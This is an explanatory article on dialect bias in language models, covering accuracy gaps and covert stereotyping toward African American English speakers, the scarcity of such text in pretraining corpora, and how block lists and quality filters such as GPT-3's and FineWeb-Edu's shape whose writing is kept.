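| Llama 3.1 70B | ReDial, 2024 | 75.9% | 71.1% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yang's version, 2026 | 73.7% | 69.3% | 17% |
| Qwen 3, largest tested | Yang's version, 2026 | 92.3% | 87.9% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 mini | Yang's version, 2026 | 90.1% | 86.7% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yang's version, 2026 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 35% |

The two versions of the test differ, but Llama 3.1 70B showed similar gaps on both, so their results can be roughly compared. The gap on planning prompts has shrunk. GPT-4o scored ten points lower in AAE than in SAE, even with step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-5.5 scored 3.5 points lower. The overall gap is still about three points, which is smaller than the 2024 averages. But GPT-5.5 makes so few mistakes in SAE that someone who writes in AAE gets a third more wrong answers. Measured by this relative increase in errors, newer models have not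 become fairer.

The problem also appears outside reasoning tests. Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, and typos widened the gap, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025).

A model that is better at recognising a dialect does not necessarily use it more. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, 2026) tested three model set-ups on 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between AAE speakers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, was the best at identifying AAE grammar, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false detections) of 0.91 out of 1, but it used the least AAE of the three when asked to continue the conversations.

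Yang also looked for where the gap arises. AAE spellings such as "buildin" tend to break into more tokens than SAE ones. But when Yang forced nine open models to read everything letter by letter, the accuracy gap widened in five and narrowed in four. The gap must therefore come largely from the weights, which are learned in training. All nine models predicted the AAE prompts less well, with perplexity higher by an average of 0.56 in natural-log units, or about 75%.

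Yang compared the directions in which different texts would push a model's weights during training. The SAE and AAE versions of one problem pushed in less similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical) than two unrelated SAE problems did (0.57). This suggests that a model learns little about handling AAE from SAE text on the same subject. However, an SAE problem and a copy with 15% of its letters deleted pushed in directions almost as dissimilar (0.36), so unfamiliar spelling may explain much of the difference. Yang trained no models, so it is unknown whether more AAE text would close the gap.

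### Judging the writer

The same pairs can reveal stereotyping. Since the 1960s linguists have used the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear one message in two dialects or languages and judge the speaker's character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues applied it to 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). One AAE text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE counterpart has "I am". Without mentioning race, they put each text into a sentence about the person who says it and recorded the probability the model assigned to various adjectives describing that person.

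A score for each adjective x compares the two versions, averaged over all the texts:

q(x) = average of log [ P(x given the AAE text) / P(x given the SAE text) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after an AAE text and 0.2% after its SAE counterpart, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average across pairs means that the model links the word more strongly with AAE than with SAE.

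Hofmann and colleagues took their adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of American students' racial stereotypes. The older models' five strongest associations with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the students' top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest adjectives were all positive when the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, but all negative when the only cue was dialect. Training on human feedback had changed how the models described African Americans when asked directly, but had not removed the negative association with AAE.

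The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched AAE writers with jobs as cooks, soldiers and guards, and SAE writers with jobs that need a degree, such as professor or economist. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE.

Here the AAE tweets were the originals and the SAE versions were translations, the opposite of ReDial, so any awkwardness from rewriting should have counted against the SAE versions. Formality is a more serious worry. The SAE version of the dream tweet also changes "cus" to "because", so a model might be reacting to casual spelling. Hofmann and colleagues tested noisy text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not fully account for the results. Individual features of AAE, including habitual "be",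 also triggered the stereotypes on their own.

Real decisions often involve comparing people. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini. Each rated the tweets separately and then side by side. The researchers measured the difference in ratings with Cohen's d, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

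When the models rated tweets separately, they scored SAE tweets higher on every positive trait and lower on every negative one. The effect was 0.59–0.69 for "articulate" in all three models, but below 0.2 for "determined". When the models rated tweets side by side, the gaps mostly grew, and DeepSeek-V3's d values rose by 52% on average. Other versions of Llama showed bias in the same direction, but their side-by-side effects were weaker than those in Llama 3.1 8B, so the increase is not universal.

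Labelling the tweets as SAE or AAE widened the side-by-side gap further for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models respond more favorably when race is explicit. But Hofmann's study asked about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect, and safety training may have covered races more thoroughly than ways of speaking. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found that naming the dialect increased bias in German, where every model linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives.

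Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. When the model rated the two versions separately, the gap narrowed for half of the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight. Training a model to produce equal scores in one setting evidently doesn't remove the underlying association between dialect and traits.

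Comparing only SAE and AAE can't separate prejudice about race from prejudice about prestige, so Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. A model that marks down Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English is presumably reacting to prestige, since both point to a Nigerian writer. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties and asked ten open-weight models to judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate. The models gave more than 500,000 scores on words such as "reliable" and "shady", and they attached different stereotypes to different varieties.

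Abdullah and Orji chose housing because, in American telephone experiments, landlords had offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that the bias lies in the probabilities of words and not in the text a model writes, so ordinary tests of a model's output would miss it. For the same reason, the scores do not measure how often a housing company's software would turn someone away.

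The planning gap has shrunk, but none of these studies shows the same for stereotyping. Their measures differ too much to tell whether stereotyping is weaker than in 2024, though it was present in every set of models tested.

The paired test can also be done with speech, without translating anything. In a University of Washington study that Schlosser (2026) describes in *Accent bias*, speakers from several countries read the same script. Models from Google and OpenAI scored the American and British speakers higher than the Chinese and Nigerian ones. Wording cannot explain the gap, but differences in fluency or recording quality might explain some of it.

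## African American English in the corpora used for pretraining

Yang's tests traced most of the accuracy gap between SAE and AAE prompts to the models' learned weights. One possible cause is that the training text contains very little AAE. OpenAI and Meta have not released the corpora used to train GPT-4o and Llama 3, so researchers look for AAE in open corpora instead. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 of these, asked native speakers to check a sample of the results, and tested how 16 filters score AAE. Their work extends a 2021 audit of a single corpus.

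### The 2021 audit of C4

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, the corpus Google built to train its T5 model. Google started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its filters dropped lines that had fewer than three words or lacked closing punctuation, pages of fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. They also dropped every page containing any word on a block list originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

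The block list cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%) and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (21%). The share of text removed was larger, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

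The block list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled AAE and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English, the classifier's nearest equivalent to SAE. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were labelled white-aligned English and 0.07% AAE. Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use block lists on web text, partly because how offensive a word is depends on who uses it.

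*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the same block list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the block list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of the flagged text and would have kept 88.5% of it. The study does not show how the filters treat AAE, since sentences about a group need not be in its dialect, but it suggests that the list's faults are not limited to 2019 web pages.

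### A classifier built from tweets and census data

Web pages seldom include information about who wrote them, so both teams identified AAE by its words, using a classifier described in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). Blodgett and colleagues built it from 59.2 million geolocated tweets sent in the United States in 2013. They matched each location to a census area of 600 to 3,000 people and assigned each author the average racial make-up of the areas they had tweeted from.

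They then fitted a model with four "topics", one each for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian populations. A topic here is just a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The model assumes that someone tweeting from a mostly Black area takes more words from the African American topic, but it lets the mixture change from one message to the next, since people switch between varieties. The strength of a word as a sign of AAE is a ratio:

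r(w) = P(w | African American topic) / P(w | the other topics)

For "iont", a spelling of "I don't", the ratio is 931. For "talmbout" ("talking about") it is 810.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists already knew about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were more strongly associated with the African American topic than with the white topic. The exception was "brotha", which had passed into general use. Users whose words came mostly from the African American topic also used habitual "be" about 12 times as often as users aligned with the white topic.

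The program estimates how much of a new document comes from each of the four topics. Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAE if the African American topic had the largest share, even if that share was below half.

The classifier ignores word order, which matters for a dialect defined largely by grammar. The words in "Sue be singing" are all ordinary English, so habitual "be" in standard spelling hardly affects the score. The check on tweets worked because people who used AAE grammar also tended to use AAE spellings. On web pages, the classifier could miss AAE that an editor or transcriber has put into standard spelling, and it could mislabel text with unusual spellings unrelated to AAE.

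### How much AAE the corpora contain

Deas and colleagues scanned eight corpora in full and took a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest. The table shows some of them, including the version of C4 without the block list.

| Corpus | Example of a model trained on it | Documents labelled AAE | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | none given | 15,907 | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | OpenLlama | 63,189 | 0.007% |
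| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | DCLM-Baseline | 11,673 | 0.01% |
| FineWeb (sample) | none given | 10,470 | 0.03% |
| C4 | T5 | 280,604 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | GPT-J | 109,333 | 0.08% |
| C4 without the block list | none | 447,032 | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon | 1,143,244 | 0.12% |
| Dolma | OLMo | 3,119,429 | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | none given | 684,099 | 0.18% |

Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it keeps only educational text. In the other corpora, they put the share of documents in African American English (AAE) at 0.007% to 0.18%. RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering, has the highest share. That figure is uncertain, because 684,099 AAE documents in a sample of 176 million would be 0.39% rather than 0.18%. Either way, at least 99.6% of its documents are not AAE.

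For comparison, Deas and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of African Americans, or about 10% of Americans, speak AAE. That share is a poor target for a corpus of written text because AAE has mostly been spoken and its speakers also write SAE. Nobody knows how much of a representative sample of the web would be in AAE, but the gap between 10% and 0.07% is far too wide to be explained only by AAE being mostly spoken and its speakers also writing SAE.

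Pooling the corpora yields fewer distinct African American English documents than the sum of their counts, because 17% of these documents appear in more than one corpus. Dolma, for example, includes C4.

The block list removed 166,428 of C4's 447,032 AAE documents, or 37%, which is close to the 42% found in 2021. Deas and colleagues ran a program that detects 17 grammatical features of AAE, and every feature was less frequent in the text that remained. Zero copula, as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards. C4 therefore gave models less AAE to train on and a distorted sample of its grammar.

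### Checking the classifier

Deas and colleagues recruited three native speakers of AAE who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics, and paid them $22.50 an hour. Together they judged 1,054 documents that the classifier had labelled AAE, three quarters of them from filtered C4. They used four-point scales to rate whether a human had written each document and whether any part of it showed features of AAE.

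The share with AAE features fell as the classifier grew more confident:

| Classifier's AAE score | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

A useful classifier should show the opposite trend. The annotators are unlikely to be the problem, because they agreed well on this question. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.75 after the ratings were reduced to yes or no, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 23% figure, however, is based on only about 105 documents.

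Deas and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to single tokens, such as abbreviations in search keywords and names like "Lil Wayne". Their examples support this. A list of rappers' names in RedPajama scored 0.80, as did a block of hash signs in a code file. A fragment of machine-readable test data scored 0.57. Such mistakes are unsurprising because the classifier was trained on tweets by people with fewer than 1,000 followers, not on web pages.

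About 42% of the C4 documents that scored 0.5 or more contain AAE features, based on annotators' judgments weighted by the size of each score band. But only 60,204 of the 280,604 documents counted as AAE scored that high, and the table gives no judgments for the rest. If the same 42% applied to all 280,604, the share of AAE in C4 would be about 0.03%, not 0.07%. The classifier also tends to overlook AAE in standard spelling, which would raise the true share by an unknown amount. Deas and colleagues' counts are therefore rough, but the errors would have to be enormous to make AAE common in any of these corpora.

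### Who wrote it

A corpus could contain plenty of AAE and still poorly represent how its speakers write and talk. Deas and colleagues therefore also asked the annotators whether texts with AAE features seemed to be written by a native speaker, whether they reinforced a stereotype, and whether they would be appropriate for a language model to produce.

In filtered C4, 51% of the texts with AAE features seemed unlikely to have been written by native speakers. The annotators thought that 70% of these had no human author. The others included posts by companies imitating AAE, one of which told customers to "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum posts that exaggerated AAE features for effect. Some documents labelled AAE contained other varieties, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

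Combining this with the previous check gives a rough estimate of the amount of authentic AAE in C4. If 42% of the labelled documents have AAE features and native speakers wrote 49% of those, only about one labelled document in five is authentic AAE. That would be about 58,000 documents, or 0.016% of C4.

Lyrics are another source of distortion. Deas and colleagues searched the AAE documents for any run of eight tokens that also occurs in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. They found one in 12% of the documents in filtered C4, and in nearly 15% without the block list. They regard these figures as lower bounds, since the search misses songs outside the collection and changed spellings such as "goin" for "going". But eight tokens is only about six words, so some everyday phrases will match by chance. With runs of 13 tokens, which rarely match by chance, the share ranges from about 2% to 50%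 depending on the corpus.

Hip hop is a real use of AAE, but rappers write for performance. A model trained on AAE mainly through lyrics may learn little about how a speaker would ask it about a tax form.

The annotators judged 28.9% of the texts in filtered C4 inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. These two figures are much less reliable than the others. Only 41 texts had the overlapping ratings needed to measure agreement, and kappa was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02, no better than chance, for stereotypes. Deas and colleagues deliberately left both terms undefined because they wanted personal reactions, so the percentages show how often one of three people objected to a text, not how many of the texts AAE speakers in general would reject.

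Both shares were above 40% in text from the version of C4 without the block list, which complicates the 2021 advice. Abandoning the list would have increased the number of AAE documents in C4 by 59%, but a larger proportion of them would have been lyrics or text that annotators found objectionable. The list was also easy to evade. Some of the texts that annotators objected to had got past it because their swear words were misspelt or masked with asterisks.

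### Sixteen filters

Most developers now use trained filters alongside or instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 trained filters. Some detect English or toxic language. Others compare a page with a sample of supposedly good writing, such as Wikipedia or books, and a few use a language model to rate the page.

To compare scores on different scales, they converted each one to a z-score, which is the score minus the filter's average, divided by the filter's standard deviation. If a filter's average is 0.40 and its standard deviation is 0.20, a page that scores 0.30 has a z-score of −0.5. Where a low score meant good text, they reversed the sign so that a higher z-score always meant a better chance of staying in the corpus.

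The first test compared 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 that had an African American English (AAE) score of at least 0.8 with an equal number that the classifier rated just as clearly white-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the white-aligned documents a higher average score.

Two of the three exceptions are surprising because they use Wikipedia as their model of good writing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes the common view that filtering by resemblance to Wikipedia mainly preserves SAE. Three other filters that draw on Wikipedia did favour SAE, so using Wikipedia does not by itself determine which variety a filter favours. One possible explanation for the two exceptions is that the classifier tends to label pages about rappers as AAE, and such pages may resemble Wikipedia's articles on music.

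That possibility points to a flaw in the comparison. Deas and colleagues took only documents scoring 0.8 or more, and annotators had found AAE features in just 30% of such documents in C4. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in this test were keyword lists, track listings and other junk text, which filters should mark down. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter on average, which could affect some filters. The result is therefore good evidence that most filters mark down documents this classifier labels AAE, but weaker evidence that they mark down actual AAE.

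An average score also isn't enough to work out how many documents a filter would remove, because that depends on the cut-off the developer sets. One of the Wikipedia-based exceptions appears to be the filter that RedPajama's developers used, yet RedPajama has a smaller share of AAE than any other corpus in the study except FineWeb-Edu.

A second test avoided the classifier's mistakes on web pages by using text from known sources: 11,787 passages of transcribed conversation, 10,000 hip hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the highest scores to the conversations, which were the most natural AAE, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, because transcripts of conversation are scarce online and filters can only keep text that has been collected.

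Filters can also favour some writers of SAE over others, as a separate study of the GPT-3 filter and school newspapers found.

### What it would take to reach 1%

Suppose a developer wanted AAE to make up 1% of the documents in C4. Added documents also enlarge the corpus, so the number needed, x, satisfies:

(280,604 + x) / (365,000,000 + x) = 0.01

This gives x ≈ 3.4 million, about 12 times as many AAE documents as C4 has now. Classifier errors hardly change x, which rises to about 3.6 million if only 42% of the existing documents are really AAE.

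Dropping the block list would supply 166,428 documents, about 5% of what is needed. Copying over the documents labelled AAE in Dolma, which has about 2.8 million beyond those it shares with C4, would supply most of the rest. But these come from much the same kinds of web page. If they are like C4's, about one in five would be AAE by a native speaker, and the developer would nearly reach the target number while adding a great deal of junk text and imitation AAE.

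Tweets would be another easy way to reach the number, but at about 20 words each, 3.4 million tweets come to some 70 million words, or less than 0.05% of the text in C4. Models learn from tokens, so a target counted in documents can be met with very little training text.

If the new documents were instead as long as the average one in C4, about 430 tokens, the developer would need nearly 1.5 billion tokens. The main public source of natural AAE speech is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), from which Deas and colleagues took their conversations. It has transcripts of more than 220 interviews with people born between 1888 and 2005, according to ORAAL, the University of Oregon website that hosts it. The first 100 or so interviews came to roughly a million words, or about 10,000 words each, according to LINGUIST List's 2018 *Software* announcement. At that length, 1.5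 billion tokens would take about 145,000 interviews, more than 600 times as many as CORAAL has.

Oral history archives could supply some of this. Moeller, Davis and colleagues (2024) are turning the University of Florida's Joel Buchanan Archive of African American Oral History into a searchable corpus, with software to align the recordings with their transcripts and tag AAE features. Even a large archive would fall far short of 145,000 interviews, and the people interviewed might not agree to this use. The register may not be ideal either, since telling an interviewer about one's childhood is different from typing a request to a chatbot. Older corpora of AAE have used television subtitles and lyrics, which are plentiful but scripted.

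A target of 1% is arbitrary, and a developer may not need to get close to it. For continued pretraining, a few million words of good AAE transcripts might be more useful than millions of web pages that mostly aren't in AAE.

### What the shortage causes

Neither audit trained a model to test whether a shortage of AAE text makes models worse at AAE. Dodge and colleagues wrote that removing minority text has the "direct consequence" that models will perform poorly on it. Deas and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the shortage of AAE "may underlie" models' difficulties with it. This explanation fits with how language models learn, but a model could also do worse on AAE because of its later training, or because AAE questions differ from SAE ones in ways that more text would not fix.

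Testing the idea directly would mean training several models that differ only in how much AAE their training data contains. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment that varied how strictly the data was filtered. They made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text, and trained models of different sizes on each. Small models did better on filtered text, but once a model had at least 330 million weights and trained for long enough, the unfiltered text gave the best results. If this holds at full scale, a developer with enough computing power could loosen the filters without losing general quality, which would remove one of the main reasons for excluding unusual text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole of Common Crawl, unfiltered text might become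 the better choice at around 10^30 arithmetic operations.

Their experiments cannot show whether the extra text helps with AAE. They measured each model's loss mainly on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of computer-generated texts. AAE makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4 and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, by Deas and colleagues' count, so even a large improvement on AAE would have had no visible effect on the loss.

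## High-school newspapers and the GPT-3 quality filter

Deas and colleagues tested how 16 filters score African American English (AAE). A filter can also rank people who all write something close to Standard American English (SAE), as Gururangan, Card and colleagues showed in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

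### How the filter scores a page

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes the original filter. To keep out junk such as privacy policies, computer code and pornography, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish examples of good text from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The good examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds. In the rebuilt version it gives a weight to each word or short word sequence, adds up the weights of those on the page, and turns the sum, s, into a score between 0 and 1:

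score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose "the treaty" has a weight of 1.2 and "my locker" has a weight of −0.8. A page with both has a sum of 0.4 and a score of 0.60. Without "the treaty", the sum is −0.8 and the score is 0.31. Training sets the weights, and a sequence tends to get a positive weight if it is more typical of the three model collections than of the web as a whole.

OpenAI did not use a fixed pass mark. For each page, its program drew a random number from a distribution in which most values are small, and kept the page if the number was greater than one minus the score. With the setting OpenAI chose, the chance of keeping a page works out as:

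P(kept) = (2 − score)^−9

A page that scores 0.99 has a 91% chance of entering the corpus. The chance is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0.001. The filter discarded about 98.7% of the web data, according to *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021).

Gururangan and colleagues had no access to the filter or to GPT-3's training data, so they built a copy from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish 80 million words each of Wikipedia, a large collection of ebooks and a public imitation of WebText from 240 million words of Common Crawl. The copy classified 91.7% of unseen test texts correctly, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how closely its scores match the original's.

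The score measures how closely a page resembles three collections, each with its own typical authors, and not whether the page is true, clear or well written. Most of Wikipedia's editors are men, and few live in rural areas. In the imitation of WebText, 1% of the web domains supply 75% of the documents, and the most common sites include the BBC and the *New York Times*. Reddit's users tend to be young and male, so young people helped choose these pages, but professional journalists wrote many of them.

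### What raised or lowered an article's score

Gururangan and colleagues collected articles from school newspaper websites that used the same WordPress template. They kept articles from 2010 to 2019 and left out schools with fewer than 100 articles. The filter was more likely to classify the school articles as low quality than articles from popular news sites, which is unsurprising because it was trained partly on professional news.

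To see which features affected the score, they fitted a regression to 10,000 opinion pieces. Topic had the largest effect. On a scale of 0 to 100, a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than one entirely about food. Sport scored 25 points above food, and music 11. A topic whose leading words were "Christmas", "dress" and "holiday" scored 6 points below food, and school and college life scored 4 points below. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and each doubling of an article's length raised it by 9.

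These effects add up. Compare a 600-word piece about the election that avoids "I" and "you" with a 300-word first-person piece about dressing for the holidays:

34.6 + 5.6 + 5.4 + 8.8 ≈ 54 points

The regression accounts for about a third of the variation in scores, so two pieces that match on all these features can still score very differently. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that filtering by resemblance to Wikipedia mainly preserves neutral, semi-formal prose in the third person, which fits the pronoun effect. Teenagers writing about their own lives are likely to lose points on both topic and pronouns, even if their grammar is perfect.

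### Which schools scored higher

For the second analysis, Gururangan and colleagues averaged each newspaper's scores and matched the school to census data for its ZIP code or county. Average scores rose with home values (a correlation of 0.27) and with the share of adults with a degree (0.30). They fell as the rural share of the county's population (−0.30) and its 2016 Republican vote (−0.33) rose.

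Since wealth, education and city life tend to go together, a regression on 968 schools estimated the effect of each with the others held constant:

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural, rather than entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All adults in the ZIP code have a degree, rather than none | +5.9 |
| Public school, rather than private | +1.5 |
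| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

All five effects are statistically significant. The student-teacher ratio made no significant difference, nor did being a charter or magnet school (two kinds of specialised public school).

Each effect is small, but they can add up. One public school might have 2,000 students in a fully urban county, in a ZIP code where 70% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students in a fully rural county, where those figures are 20% and $100,000. The predicted gap between their scores is 6.9 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 1.8, or about 15 points. OpenAI's rule for keeping pages would magnify it, because an article scoring 0.50 has a 2.6% chance of being kept and one scoring 0.35 has a 1.1% chance. This is only an illustration, since articles from one school vary widely and the few with very high scores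 would make up much of what the rule keeps.

The regression explains just 14% of the variation between schools. Gururangan and colleagues consider even that notable, because the filter receives only the text, not the school's location. The reason for the differences is less clear, because the school regression does not control for topic, and topic had a far larger effect on the opinion pieces than any demographic feature had on the schools. If students at large urban schools write more about national politics, the filter would favour them for their subjects rather than their way of writing. In either case, the corpus would contain less text from the rural school. The main regression also leaves out race, so it provides no evidence about how the filter treats Black or Latino students.

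### Comparing the filter with human judgements

Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with three kinds of human judgement, because a developer might argue that the higher-scoring articles really are better.

Articles from news outlets with high and low ratings for factual reliability got almost the same scores. The difference across about 17,600 articles was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), so any real difference is probably small.

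The second test used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The examiners' marks had a correlation of only 0.12 with the filter's scores, and so account for about 1.4% of the variation in them. The essay question predicted the filter's scores far better. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than those about whether to travel in a group, a question that tends to draw out personal experiences.

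Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, the filter scored non-fiction and novels above poetry and plays.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the filter embodies a "language ideology", linguists' term for the often unspoken beliefs that make some ways of using language seem better than others. Choosing Wikipedia, books and news as the standard implies that other writing is worth less. They accept that the human judgements also have ideologies, since literary prizes have mostly gone to white men. They argue that no standard is neutral, so developers should state and justify the one they choose.

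Filtering can still be useful. OpenAI reported that its filter improved the model's predictions on several kinds of text, and without any filter a small model would spend much of its training on boilerplate. But according to Gururangan and colleagues, later work found that filtering too aggressively in this way made models worse at other tasks.

### Teenagers' writing, but not youth slang

The study provides little evidence about teenagers' slang or group chats, because student journalists write for publication and teachers probably help to shape some of the articles. Shorter and more personal writing would presumably score even lower, given the effects of length and pronouns, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test such writing. The study also does not separate age from inexperience, because it compares students with professional journalists and with one another, but not with adult amateurs.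 The filter may therefore penalise inexperienced writers of any age.

The demographic data describe places, not individual authors. A ZIP code can contain several very different schools, and a student from a poor family may write for a newspaper in a rich area. The sample also omits schools that could not run a website, and probably some of the richest schools, which may have their own publishing systems.

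Gururangan and colleagues did not have GPT-3's data or filter, so they could not show that the filter's preferences had affected GPT-3's behaviour. They also refused on principle to train a language model on the articles, because the students and the people they write about are minors. They had not asked the students for consent to collect the articles, so they kept the text private and published only the demographic data and average score for each school. Anyone who wants to add teenagers' writing to a corpus would face the same objection, even if the writing is already on public websites.

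### Scoring for educational value

Many developers now score pages for educational value rather than resemblance to a set of reference texts. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how this works for FineWeb-Edu, the corpus in which Deas and colleagues found the smallest share of AAE. A Llama 3 model scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. The developers trained a much smaller model to reproduce these scores, ran it on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

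The instructions to Llama 3 emphasised grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that the filter would not favour only highly technical pages. Text that could teach schoolchildren is quite different from text schoolchildren write. The filter raised the share of pages about education and history and reduced the share about entertainment, film and travel.

The developers also trained models on the corpus with and without the educational filter, which the school newspaper study could not do. The models had 1.71 billion weights and were trained on 350 billion tokens each. The filter raised the score on the MMLU test from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. But the models trained without the filter had lower perplexity on AAE tweets and Reddit posts, meaning they predicted these texts better, while those trained on the filtered corpus, FineWeb-Edu, were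 better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers. Some of the difference may come from overlap between the training and test texts, which the developers did not remove because they wanted to see what each corpus covered.

Educational scoring is widely used. *Apertus* (2025), an open model, was trained partly on FineWeb-Edu. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training began with the top 50% of pages by educational score and later narrowed to the top 35%. The main alternative, described in *DataComp-LM* (2024), resembles OpenAI's method but uses instructions and answers to questions as its examples of good text. According to Mohri and colleagues, the resulting corpus, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl, which makes the whole process about as strict as GPT-3's filter.

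Style still affects the scores of newer filters that rate pages for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. They scored both versions with three current educational filters. With FineWeb-Edu's filter, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6–7% of pages moved from rejection to acceptance. The average rose more with the other two filters. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas. Part of the rise may be deserved, since rewriting a messy page can make it easier to learn from. But when people scored 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama model, their scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The scores of these pages had changed unusually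 much after rewriting, so the typical discrepancy may be smaller.

In *Edu-QuRating* (2026), the newest version of the method, models trained on a new selection of educational pages scored higher than a model trained on FineWeb-Edu. The best results on general tasks came from replacing half of the educational pages with DCLM's web text. Each mixture had only one training run, so small differences could be chance. The comparison does not include tests on informal writing.

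### Repeating the test on other writers

The closest follow-up, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), studies the same question with different writers. It used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to find out who had made them, then ran ten filters, including the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, on another page from each site. Six filters scored quality in some way and four checked whether a page was in English.

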